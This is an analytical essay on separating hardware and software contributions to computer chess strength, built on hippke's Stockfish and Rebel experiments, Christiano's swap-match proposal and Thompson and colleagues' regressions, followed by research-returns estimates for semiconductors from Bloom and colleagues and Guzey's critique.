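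| History | *h*, points per tenfold computing power | *s*, points per year from software | Slope found | Total gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hardware | 242 | 0 | 242 | 34 |
| Roughly equal | 121 | 19 | 242 | 36 |
| All software | 0 | 38.5 | 242 | 38.5 |

All three histories come close to the measured total of 37.6 points a year, and the data are too rough to choose between them on that basis.

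R-squared can't separate the effects of hardware and software either. If software had produced the entire rise, with ratings going up by the same amount every year, computing power would still explain 88% of the variation in ratings, because the year explains 88% of the variation in computing power. Thompson and colleagues reported the same figure. The exact match is partly luck, because the growth of computing power was estimated from 43 programs and the ratings line from 31, and real progress was never perfectly steady. Even so, an R-squared of 0.88 is not evidence against a large role for software.

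Software did not produce the whole rise in playing strength, because testers have repeatedly made unchanged engines stronger by giving them more computation. The regression adds nothing to what those experiments show about hardware's share.

Some of the computing-power figures also reflect software progress. Thompson and colleagues had data on positions per second for only 35 of their 46 programs. For eight more, they estimated the rate from search depth or from the number of instructions the computer could execute per second. Search depth is a poor substitute because better pruning lets a program search deeper on the same computer, so the estimate would treat better software as faster hardware.

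### Programs that depart from the trend

Separating the effects of hardware and algorithms requires programs that ran on unusually fast or slow computers for their time. Deep Blue is the clearest case. Its speed of 200 million positions per second corresponds to a rating of 3,087 on Thompson and colleagues' line. The table compares it with two later engines on ordinary processors, using speeds estimated from CCRL's reference machine.

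| Program | Positions per second | Rating on the line | Estimated rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 3,087 | 2,700 to 2,860 | 230 to 390 below |
| Deep Rybka 3, 2008 | About 6 million | 2,718 | 3,202 | About 480 above |
| Stockfish 13, 2021 | About 9 million | 2,763 | 3,547 | About 780 above |

The later programs are much stronger than their speed predicts, as one would expect if software had improved, and the differences are too large to be explained by the typical error of 180 points. If computing power explained nearly everything, the differences should be small and should not depend on the date.

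These three programs were hand-picked, and their ratings come from separate pools of opponents. Even so, a 300-point error in the Stockfish row would still leave it nearly 500 points above the line. Programs this far from the line must be rare in Thompson and colleagues' sample, perhaps because teams brought faster computers to championships than volunteers used for rating lists.

### The authors' defence

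Thompson and colleagues recognised that correlations between rising trends can mislead. They wrote that they relied more on experiments in each field than on their own statistics to show that computing power causes better performance. In weather forecasting, for example, the US agency NOAA can test the value of a computer twice as fast by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. A better forecast helps justify buying the faster machine.

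Thompson repeated this argument in MIT News' *Q&A*, where he said that such tests answer the question of causation "partially". He added that forecasts improved sharply when NOAA installed a much larger computer. Such a sudden change is better evidence than two smooth trends, because the forecasting methods have less time to change.

The argument establishes the direction of cause and effect, and chess has plenty of similar experiments, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. An experiment that holds the software fixed measures *h*, while the regression also includes the gains from several years of software progress. If *h* was the 200 points per tenfold improvement in hardware that Deep Blue's engineers planned on, hardware added 28 points a year, or 74% of the total, and better software could have added the rest.

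The paper's second argument is that owners would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers across the five fields studied if the machines had not helped. For chess, this evidence stops in the 1990s. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess computers peaked around Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell. They acknowledged in a footnote that chess programmers may have been less careful after 1997 about proving that extra computation was worth its price.

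The disagreement with Grace is partly about definitions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published her report, defined algorithmic progress in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* as better performance from a fixed amount of hardware. Thompson and colleagues counted some of the same progress under computing power, because their category includes software gains that depend on faster machines, such as when an inefficient algorithm becomes the better choice once there is enough computation to run it. Thompson told MIT News that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to benefit from computers 10 or 100 times as powerful.

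Suppose a new evaluation function adds nothing on a computer from 1995 but 100 points on one from 2015. A tester who compares the old and new programs on the 2015 computer will credit all 100 points to software. Under the broader definition, they count as gains from computing power. Both descriptions are reasonable because the gain required both the new program and the new computer, but a forecaster can't use the broader definition to work out what faster chips would have achieved without better software.

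### The test on changes

In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues tried to remove the shared trend with first differences. This method compares the change in rating from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. If both quantities merely drift upwards, larger jumps in computing power should not coincide with larger jumps in rating.

For chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 93 points, well under half the original estimate of 242. The standard error was 55, so the result is significant only at the 10% level, and R-squared fell from 0.88 to 0.03. At face value, hardware would account for 13 points a year, or about a third of the total. The authors noted that the test is demanding because it counts only immediate effects, and programmers may need time to exploit new hardware.

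This test doesn't support the 88% figure, but its lower figure isn't a good replacement because the chess data look wrong. The regression has 82 observations, although the main one had 31 programs and the whole collection had 46. Its typical error is 1,767 points, while the entire rise from 1957 to 2021 was about 2,750. The reported standard error also implies that computing power typically changed more than a thousandfold between one observation and the next. Missing values entered as zeros could produce numbers like these, but that is a guess.

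A more direct remedy is to add the year to the main regression as a second variable. None of the paper's chess regressions does this. Thompson and colleagues did remove the time trend from their data on oil exploration, where drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. Chess needs the same adjustment because better algorithms make a given rating easier to reach over time.

Even that regression would probably not settle how much of the rise came from hardware. The year explains 88% of the variation in computing power, which leaves only 12% for estimating a separate hardware effect. If the typical prediction error stayed at 180 points, the standard error of the hardware effect would rise from 16 points per tenfold increase in computing power to about 47. The 95% margin of error would be nearly 100 points either way, or about 36 percentage points in hardware's share of the rise.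 An estimate of 60% would therefore be compatible with a true share anywhere from a quarter to nearly all.

More programs would narrow the margin only if some were new programs run on slow computers or old programs run on fast ones. Testers can create those combinations themselves. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did so with two versions of Stockfish and found that extra computation accounted for 30% to 50% of the gain between 2013 and 2021.

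## What happens when old and new programs swap machines?

An old and a new chess engine can be paired with an old and a new computer in four ways. The historical record mostly covers old engines on old computers and new engines on new ones, but testers have since tried versions of the other two pairings. Measured by the computation saved, software did less than hardware to make a 1995 champion's level of play easy to achieve, but more to make today's level possible.

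### Christiano's two matches

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, offered up to $10,000 in 2021 for a clean version of this experiment. His proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), measures an engine by the computation it needs to reach a fixed level of play. It consists of two matches:

- The old engine runs on a computer of its own day, and the tester slows the new engine until the two are equally strong.
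- The new engine runs on a computer of its own day, and the tester gives the old engine more and more computation until the two are equally strong.

Suppose, using Christiano's made-up figures, that the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's power in the first match, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power in the second. Newer software then cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new level. Christiano counts the factor of 100 as simply better software, because the new program does the old program's job on the old program's machine. He attributes the remaining factor of 100 to adaptation, meaning that programmers now write for bigger computers and some of their work helps only on those machines. The bigger computers also make a separate contribution, which a tester can measure directly.

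The distinction matters when forecasting what a company would gain by hiring many more programmers without buying more computers. The company could still expect plain improvements, but not those that depend on larger machines. Christiano warned that the first match may understate plain improvement, since few people still try to write the best possible engine for a slow computer.

He also asked testers to match the old machine's memory, check the results against a third engine, and leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned knowledge that would have taken too much computation to produce in the old engine's day. Otherwise the new engine would benefit from work done on large modern computers even when it ran on the old machine.

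In the replies, hippke predicted that software would account for about 70% of the gain since 1997, give or take ten percentage points. He compared the 700 points that Stockfish had gained from software in eight years with 375 points from hardware, at 70 points per doubling. He wrote that hardware had become 400 times faster, but 375 points is only 5.4 doublings, or about 40-fold, so 400 was probably a typo for 40. Both point estimates were too high, because the 700 points came from self-play and the consumer processors that hippke later compared had become only eight times faster.

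### Modern software on a 1990s computer

A year earlier, hippke had run something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) describes 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slowed-down copies of itself and several older engines. From these, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's rating of 2,850 on a machine executing 68 million instructions per second. Intel's 100-megahertz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, executed about 70 million, so by this estimate a home computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him.

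This is a hardware overhang, meaning that the machine existed but nobody had written the software. The post put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. It was smaller on the slowest machines, where no program could search enough to play well.

Instructions per second poorly predict how fast a chess program runs, so hippke replaced them in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* with Stockfish speeds that people had reported for old computers: 127,000 nodes per second for a Pentium III from 1999, 6,200 for a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995, and 1,000 for a 386 from 1989. The revised estimate was that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. Ordinary PC programs reached that level around 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years at most.

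Judging by hippke's own figures, the 1997 date looks too late. On the Stockfish 8 ladder, a rating of 2,850 corresponds to about 83,000 nodes per move. At the 22.5 seconds per move used to calibrate the ladder, that takes 3,700 nodes per second, which the 1995 Pentium exceeded. At three minutes per move, the pace of Deep Blue's match, 460 nodes per second would be enough, and even the 386 was faster. So the overhang could have been longer than ten years. But this part of the ladder is rough, ratings among engines may not match human ratings, and Stockfish had more memory in these tests than the old machines did.

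Later versions of Stockfish need even less search. In a 2025 forum thread, *The future of computer chess*, a participant quoted an estimate that Stockfish 17.1 becomes superhuman at around 100 nodes per second, along with a report of Stockfish 6 running at 1,000 nodes per second on a 386. Version 17.1 has a neural network, so each node takes much more work than in Stockfish 6, and the person quoted doubts that it could run on such old hardware at all. The two figures therefore don't show that Stockfish 17.1 could beat the world champion on a 386.

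Leela Chess Zero shows the same problem. It can beat conventional engines on modern hardware, but hippke estimated its rating at about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with half the computation. We also can't infer from an overhang that programmers could have found the software at the time. Programmers in 1994 could not have played nearly as many test games as Stockfish's developers do.

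### Rebel 6 on a modern computer

Putting an old engine on a new machine was harder. Christiano and hippke both wanted to use Fritz, a leading commercial program of the 1990s, but versions from before 2001 can't communicate with today's testing software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* explains that hippke used Rebel 6 instead, on Pohl's advice. Rebel won the world computer championship in 1992, and Schröder, who wrote it, later adapted it to the modern interface.

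Rebel 6 lost all of its first 1,000 games against Stockfish. Its published rating was 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, and Stockfish 13's was 3,544, a difference of 1,129 points. From this, hippke expected only one draw in 2,199 games, but the Elo formula gives a higher figure:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(1,129/400)) = 1 / 665, or about 0.15%.

If Rebel were rated 1,130 points below its opponent, it would be expected to score about one and a half points in 1,000 games, or three draws if it never won. It would still get no draws about one time in twenty. A score of 0 out of 1,000 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rating gap was at least about 1,130 points. It sets no upper limit, since a gap of 2,000 points would almost certainly produce the same score. It also can't show how much Rebel gained from the faster computer.

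In a second attempt, hippke rented a server and ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which hippke converted to a gap of 941 points, give or take 63. At that draw rate, the first match should have produced about nine draws, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 12,000. So something other than luck must have differed between the two runs. The command published for the first run names Stockfish 14, and that run probably used a slower computer.

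Next, hippke subtracted 941 from a rating of 3,630 for Stockfish 13 on the server, which gave Rebel a rating of 2,689. This was 274 points above Rebel's old rating of 2,415 on the Pentium. The total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server was 1,215 points, so hippke credited hardware with 23% of the progress and software with 77%.

This split is much less reliable than 1,911 games would suggest. The 2,415 rating comes from SSDF's list, while the 3,630 appears to come from CCRL's, and the two lists may be set at different levels. A 100-point mismatch would move hardware's share to roughly 16% or 28%, depending on its direction.

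The post also probably overstates the extra computation. It says that Rebel searched 17.5 million nodes per move, about 200 times the earlier 90,000, but the increase was probably only two or three times. The time limit was 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move, or 2.1 seconds per move. Each game ran on a processor core that searched 1.5 million nodes per second, so Rebel could search about 3.2 million nodes per move. On SSDF's list, it had three minutes per move. Scaling up from the speed of a 75-megahertz Pentium, a 90-megahertz one would search about 7,400 nodes per second, or 1.3 million per move. The new machine was about 200 times faster, but Rebel had only about a ninetieth of the thinking time. Two or three times the computation is unlikely to be worth 274 points, and much of the apparent gain may come from the difference in level between the two lists.

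In a simpler test that doesn't use rating lists, hippke slowed Stockfish 13 until it was roughly level with Rebel. Rebel then had 21 seconds per move and Stockfish had 0.026, which is a factor of 800, or 9.6 doublings, in about 26 years. This measures the software gain directly at one level of play, though it differs from both of Christiano's matches because the old engine ran on a modern computer.

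### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

The best-documented comparison covers a shorter period, from 2013 to 2021. For each of those two years, hippke chose a good processor costing less than about $1,000. The 2021 processor was eight times as fast, or three doublings. In games between the two versions, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well (with a range of 30 to 35), or five doublings. With only eight times as much, it made up 189 rating points of the gap.

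The published range for hardware's share, 30% to 50%, comes from dividing the 189 points gained from hardware by the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which is 631 points in self-play and 379 on CCRL's list. But both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they include only the gain from software. The total progress, from Stockfish 3 on the old computer to Stockfish 13 on the new one, also includes the 189 points from hardware. On CCRL's figures, the total is 189 + 379, or 568 points, if the gap between the versions is the same on both machines.

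| Method | Hardware | Software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, CCRL gap | 189 points | 190 points, as the remainder | 50% |
| Published, self-play gap | 189 points | 442 points, as the remainder | 30% |
| Total progress, CCRL gap | 189 points | 379 points | 33% |
| Total progress, self-play gap | 189 points | 631 points | 23% |
| Doublings of computation | 3 | 5 | 38% |

The last row is probably the most reliable because it doesn't depend on either list. It also suggests that both lists overstate the gap for the fast games that hippke played. Three doublings added 63 points each, so five would add about 315 if the gain per doubling stayed constant, and less if it shrank as usual. A gap of about 300 points would fit the matches, while 379 is somewhat high and 631 is far too high.

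Even three-eighths slightly overstates hardware's contribution, because Stockfish 3 received extra thinking time in these tests, while much of the newer processor's advantage came from extra cores, which help less than extra time.

The corrected total also weakens hippke's interpretation of the two experiments. hippke concludes that hardware's share falls from about 50% over ten years to 22% over 25, because extra computation adds fewer and fewer points. But the 50% figure divides the hardware gain by the software gap, while the 22% figure divides it by total progress. Measured against total progress, the ten-year Stockfish figure is 33%, so the decline is much smaller, and the 25-year Rebel figure is too uncertain to establish it.

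Christiano also asked for the match in the other direction. With Stockfish 3 at 10 million nodes per move, hippke found that Stockfish 13 played equally well with 375,000, a factor of 27. This is close to the factor of 32 from the first test, so there is no sign that Stockfish 13's advantage depends on a bigger computer. But the second figure comes from ten games. Even if 70% were draws, the margin of error would be about 120 Elo points either way, enough to make the factor two or three times larger or smaller. Adaptation to bigger computers over eight years could therefore be fairly large without showing up in this result.

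### Fritz and the level of play

The old engine Christiano originally proposed was the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world championship. He later used hippke's graphs to describe how it compared with Stockfish 8. He preferred Stockfish 8 to a newer version because it has no neural network, so the comparison leaves out the computation used to train one.

Christiano estimates that a team with Stockfish 8's algorithms could have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, and that a team with modern hardware and the old algorithms could have won it for far less than a thousandth of the winner's cost. That is a gain of about 5.6 doublings from software and more than ten from hardware. Hardware therefore did more to make this level of play cheaper, although Christiano thinks spending on chess software had grown faster.

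The ranking reverses at the level of play that engines had reached by 2015. Fritz gains so little from extra computation at that strength that, as Christiano put it, the old algorithms basically can't scale up to modern performance. If no affordable computer would let Fritz match Stockfish 8, then the software factor from the second of his matches is either enormous or undefined. Engines needed better software to reach this level, and faster hardware only lowered the cost of reaching it.

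The two readings apply to different practical questions. Christiano was interested in what would happen if one project suddenly had software twenty years ahead of its rivals. In computer chess in 1995, such a project could have matched the leader with a fiftieth of the computation. That is a large advantage, but a rival with 50 times as much computation could have cancelled it.

He added that the ratio would be much more extreme with Deep Blue as the old program. At 200 million positions per second and three minutes per move, Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions per move. On hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 to play at Kasparov's level, which is over 400,000 times fewer. This ratio exaggerates the difference in algorithms because Deep Blue's chess chips worked very differently from a PC program, but it shows how much the answer can depend on which old program is chosen,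 even between old programs only two years apart.

The pace of software progress also varies with the comparison. From Fritz to Stockfish 8, the saving in computation doubled every 3.7 years, measured at the 1995 level of play. From Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, it doubled every 1.6 years. Programmers may have worked faster in the later period, when Stockfish had many contributors and a large testing network. But the later comparison was also made at a much higher level of play, where older programs gain less from extra computation, which alone would make the saving look larger.

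### Why there is no single share

The discussion of the Fritz graphs also produced a rough formula that explains much of this. It leaves out all constants and sets

Elo = log(log *C*) + *t*,

where *C* is computation, *t* is time and the logarithms are natural. The first term gives the diminishing returns to computation, in the same form as one of the curves that fitted Komodo's results. The second term says that better software adds points at a steady rate. If computation grows exponentially, one can choose the unit of time so that *C* = *e*^*t*, which makes log *C* equal to *t*. Then

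Elo = log *t* + *t*, and the rate of gain is 1/*t* + 1.

Hardware contributes the 1/*t* term and software the 1. Hardware's share of current progress is therefore 1/(1 + *t*), which falls continuously, from above half before *t* = 1 to below half afterwards. The table shows the gains over successive periods, each twice as long as the one before.

| Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Hardware's share |
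|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.5 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 58% |
| *t* = 1 to 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 41% |
| *t* = 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 2 | 26% |
| *t* = 4 to 8 | 0.69 | 4 | 15% |

The pace of computers and programmers stays constant in this model, so the share changes only because the starting and ending dates change. Fitting the formula by eye doesn't establish the year in which real chess passed *t* = 1, so the percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

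The formula also makes Christiano's adaptation factor harder to interpret. Suppose the old computer searches a million nodes per move and the new one searches 100 million. Suppose also that new software adds as many points as the old engine would gain by going from a million nodes per move to a billion. That increase raises the base-10 logarithm of computation from 6 to 9, so the new software is equivalent to multiplying the logarithm by 1.5.

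In the first match, the new engine equals the old one when the logarithm of its node count is 6/1.5, or 4. It needs 10,000 nodes to equal the old engine's million, which is 100 times fewer. In the second match, the old engine has to raise the logarithm of its node count from 8 to 8 × 1.5, or 12. It needs a trillion nodes to equal the new engine's 100 million, which is 10,000 times as many.

These are the same made-up figures as in Christiano's proposal, and he would attribute a factor of 100 to plain improvement and another 100 to adaptation. But in this model the new software adds the same number of rating points on every machine, and its programmers have not adapted anything to larger computers. The second match gives a bigger factor only because extra computation helps both engines less at a higher level. A difference between the two matches is therefore not enough to show adaptation in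 the ordinary sense.

A clearer sign of adaptation would be a rating lead for the new engine that grows as both engines get more computation. On the Computer Chess Index, however, Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 8 is smaller in slower games. More frequent draws may explain that, so the smaller lead doesn't rule out adaptation, but these ratings provide no evidence for it.

Cases where new software runs poorly, or not at all, on an old machine are better evidence of adaptation. One reader of Christiano's proposal gave the example of KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses a neural network. It reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while considering only one line of play per move, a rank older programs can't reach on large computer clusters. The reader argued that the ideas behind both kinds of program are old, and that most of the gain came from hardware fast enough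 to train the networks.

Engines may also be adapted to the amount of memory they have. They keep a table of positions they have already examined, to avoid searching them again. Another reader thought adaptation to memory was a large part of progress, because old engines had to manage with small tables and new ones use very large ones. hippke cites tests in which changing the size of the table changed Stockfish's rating by only a few points, so table size is unlikely to matter much at ordinary settings. It could matter more on a computer from the early 1990s with a few megabytes of memory in total.

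### Is ten years of software worth more than ten years of chips?

The swap experiments can also test Yudkowsky's claim that a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern one. The new program should win if, over the decade, better software reduced the computation needed to play at a given strength by a larger factor than hardware speed grew.

The Stockfish matches support Yudkowsky. The 2021 processor would have given Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation as the 2013 processor, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Stockfish 13 on the 2013 processor would therefore have won, by a margin equivalent to about two doublings of computation.

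A more public test came from ChessBase, after one of its writers heard a grandmaster and another strong player agree that engines had not really improved in ten years except through faster computers. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, played the newest version of Komodo on an Android phone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine from 2006, on a fast quad-core desktop. The phone was about 50 times slower, based on how long Komodo took to search 20 plies on each machine. Komodo won four games and drew two.

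If the engines had been equally strong, Komodo would have won all four decisive games one time in sixteen, so the match alone is not conclusive. Silver stopped at six games because he had to enter every move by hand. ChessBase also sold Komodo, as several readers noted. One reader objected that phones were only eight to ten times slower than desktops on general tests, but another had run chess programs on similar devices and found a 41-fold difference. A third had played Stockfish 5 on an iPhone against a 2006-era version of Fritz on a 16-core workstation, and reported that Fritz lost almost every game. The handicap was also harsher than Yudkowsky's claim requires, since even the version of Moore's Law with a doubling every eighteen months gives only a 40-fold gain in eight years.

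A November 2025 test used a larger handicap over a longer period. In *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, a Chess.com user gave Stockfish 1.9.1 (2011) 120 times as much time as Stockfish 17.1 (2025). The old version lost, but this was a single game.

The table compares the handicap in each test with the hardware growth expected over the same number of years, assuming the 2.2-year doubling time in Thompson and colleagues' data on chess programs.

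| Old and new program | Years apart | Old program's extra computation | Expected hardware growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | 8 | 32-fold | 12-fold | Level |
| Deep Shredder 10 and Komodo 8 | 8 | About 50-fold | 12-fold | Komodo won 5–1 |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 and 17.1 | 14 | 120-fold | 82-fold | Stockfish 17.1 won the only game |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 26 | 800-fold | 3,600-fold | Level |

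The first two rows support Yudkowsky's claim for the years from 2006 to 2021, and the third is consistent with it. The last row is evidence against it. If computing power grew 3,600-fold in 26 years, Rebel on a new computer would beat Stockfish 13 on an old one, because Rebel needs only 800 times as much computation to match Stockfish. But much of that growth came from adding processors, which Rebel can't use. A single modern core is only about 200 times as fast as the Pentium, so Rebel would still lose.

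The Fritz comparison casts more doubt on the claim for earlier decades. At the 1995 level of play, software saved a factor of 50 in about twenty years, while hardware saved a factor of over 1,000. Programmers who remember that period have tended to credit hardware. A contributor to the forum thread *Hardware vs Software* argued that modern programs would lose hundreds of rating points if limited to the speed and memory of old machines, while software might have added a couple of hundred. A contributor to another thread, *harware vs software advances*, doubted that a modern program running on a Motorola 68030, a 1980s chip, would do well against the dedicated chess computers of the time. Even on a 90-megahertz Pentium, that contributor would have bet on Genius, a leading 1990s program, over a modern one.

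On the Pentium, at least, hippke's figures suggest that this would be a bad bet. At three minutes per move, Stockfish 8 could search about 1.3 million nodes on that machine, which corresponds to a rating of about 3,215 on the ladder. Rebel 6 was rated 2,415 on the same type of computer. The ratings come from different lists, but even an error of 300 points would leave Stockfish 500 points ahead, far more than a couple of hundred. The doubt about the 68030 is more reasonable, because software gains seem to shrink on very slow machines and none of these tests matched the memory of a 1980s computer.

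In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did a similar swap with SAT solvers instead of chess programs. These solvers look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true, which has many uses in checking hardware and software designs. They ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers. Better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware to the solvers' improvement, over a period twice as long as the one in Yudkowsky's claim.

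## How much research did each gain cost?

The swap experiments measure how much computation better software saves, but not how much work the software took to write, and transistor counts likewise leave out the engineers' work. For chips, each doubling of research effort since 1971 came with about five doublings of the transistor count. For Stockfish, the most careful estimate is that doubling the research input brings only 0.83 of a doubling in efficiency, but a cruder method gives 2.4 from the same data. Much of the apparent gap between chips and chess therefore comes from the estimation methods.

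### The idea production function

Economists often describe the link between research and progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, one version of what they call an idea production function:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the efficiency of a technology, which can be the number of transistors per chip or, for a chess engine, the factor by which better software has cut the computation needed to reach a given strength. *I* is the research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, doubling them achieves less, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as the technology advances. If β were zero, a team of constant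 size could keep up the same percentage growth forever.

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so *I*^λ must grow exactly as fast as *A*^β. That means

λ × growth rate of *I* = β × growth rate of *A*,

and the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *I* is λ/β, the returns to research, *r*. When research input grows exponentially, the total of all past research grows at the same rate. So *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

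Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 2, and that 100 researchers at first achieve growth of 20% a year.

| Efficiency | Yearly growth from 100 researchers | Researchers needed for 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | 200 |
| 16 | 5% | 400 |
| 64 | 2.5% | 800 |

Research productivity halves from each row to the next, but efficiency quadruples each time the number of researchers doubles. If λ is 1, research productivity falls whenever β is above zero, but *r* still exceeds one as long as β is below one. Forecasters care whether *r* exceeds one because, in simple models, that determines whether progress would accelerate once machines do their own research.

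### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures the research behind Moore's Law. It adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, it estimates the relevant spending from the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. It then divides the total by the average earnings of men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

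The effective number of researchers working on semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year, doubling every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. In the published version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), they kept the 18-fold figure and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

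The same data imply high returns to research. Bloom and colleagues divide the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by 35% growth to get a β of 0.2. They set λ to 1, so *r* is about 5. For the whole US economy, they found a β of 3.4, which makes *r* about 0.3. Chips had the lowest β of all their cases except one measure of cotton yields. They say research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so fast, probably because computing has so many uses.

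How much research rose depends on which research is counted. In 1970, three-quarters of Intel's patents were in semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. The narrow measure in the table below therefore scales each firm's research spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors. The last column is the 21.5 doublings of the transistor count over 43 years divided by the number of doublings of research.

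| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Doublings of transistors per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Main measure | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Broad measure, conglomerates and memory makers at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, narrow measure | 347-fold | 2.5 |

All these values are well above one. The choice of λ also hardly matters, because with steady growth *r* equals the ratio of the two growth rates for any λ. If λ were 0.75, β would be 0.15 and *r* would still be 5. The wage series doesn't make much difference either. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), β stays at 0.2 with two other ways of converting spending into researchers.

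The choice of output matters more. The appendix also uses the semiconductor industry's productivity as the output instead of transistor counts, which gives a β of 0.3 and an *r* of about 3. From Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, transistors per piece of silicon doubled only every 3.3 years. That pace would also imply an *r* of about 3 if research kept growing at 6.8% a year, though these data provide no evidence that it did after 2014. Clock speed rose only 1.6-fold from 2004 to 2025, which gives an *r* of about 0.3 under the same assumption. Chip makers had stopped putting clock speed above everything else, so this figure is a poor guide to the returns to their research in general. But it shows that an industry can have a high *r* on one measure of its technology and a very low *r* on another.

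A deeper weakness is that we can't tell from two steadily rising lines whether one caused the other. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examines this problem in Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy, where research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Because of that correlation, the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that measured research had no effect (*p* = 0.13). They extended the criticism to the other cases. It seems to apply especially to chips, because Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth in the output, which left no variation for detecting an effect of research. An *r* of 5 is a good estimate only if one already believes that the research produced the progress. That is easy to believe for chips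 because we know how engineers make them, but the data don't establish it.

### Guzey's objections

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that the conclusion depends on how an idea is defined. If each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. But if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, the output of ideas rose more than a million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Both assumptions fit the same exponential curve in transistor counts. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine, which makes the cases hard to compare.

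Bloom and colleagues had already called their definition convenient and suggested that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Guzey and colleagues printed a reply with their essay in which Bloom and colleagues repeated that ideas have no natural unit and that exponential growth underlies rising living standards. This seems a fair defence of the calculation, but not of the title. The dispute doesn't affect *r*, which compares doublings with doublings and so needs no unit for ideas.

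The second objection concerns the count of researchers. Guzey and colleagues list four adjustments that together would reverse the result:

- Excluding research outside semiconductors reduces the 18-fold rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues' own narrow measure does.
- Much semiconductor research now concerns solar cells, sensors and other products, which might halve the figure to 4-fold.
- The most talented people may have moved to software, which might make the average researcher a quarter as productive and remove the rise altogether.
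- The firms have grown older and more bureaucratic, which might halve the figure again.

Guzey and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and say they find it implausible that the research needed stayed constant. The third step also looks too large. It relies on studies in which people in the top 0.25% of mathematical ability were at least about six times as likely to reach milestones such as a patent as people 0.75 percentage points lower. From this they infer that achievement falls fourfold over 0.5 points. But if it falls in a straight line from 6 to 1 over 0.75 points, it is 2.7 after 0.5 points, a 2.25-fold fall. With that correction, the four steps leave the research needed for a doubling about where it was in 1971 instead of halving it.

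In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's Law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. Their method also partly accounts for talent, since less able researchers should earn less and so add less to spending. Guzey and colleagues answered that pay varies less than ability does.

All four adjustments would raise *r*. If effective research only quadrupled (two doublings), the transistor count doubled almost eleven times for each doubling of effective research. So the objections weaken the claim that chip research has become less productive, and they give no reason to think its returns were low.

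### Intel's spending

Yudkowsky counted Intel as a case of high returns because the computing power of its processors had doubled faster than its investment had. In a footnote, he credits Carl Shulman with observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people, presumably the number it would have if its workforce had grown as fast as computing power.

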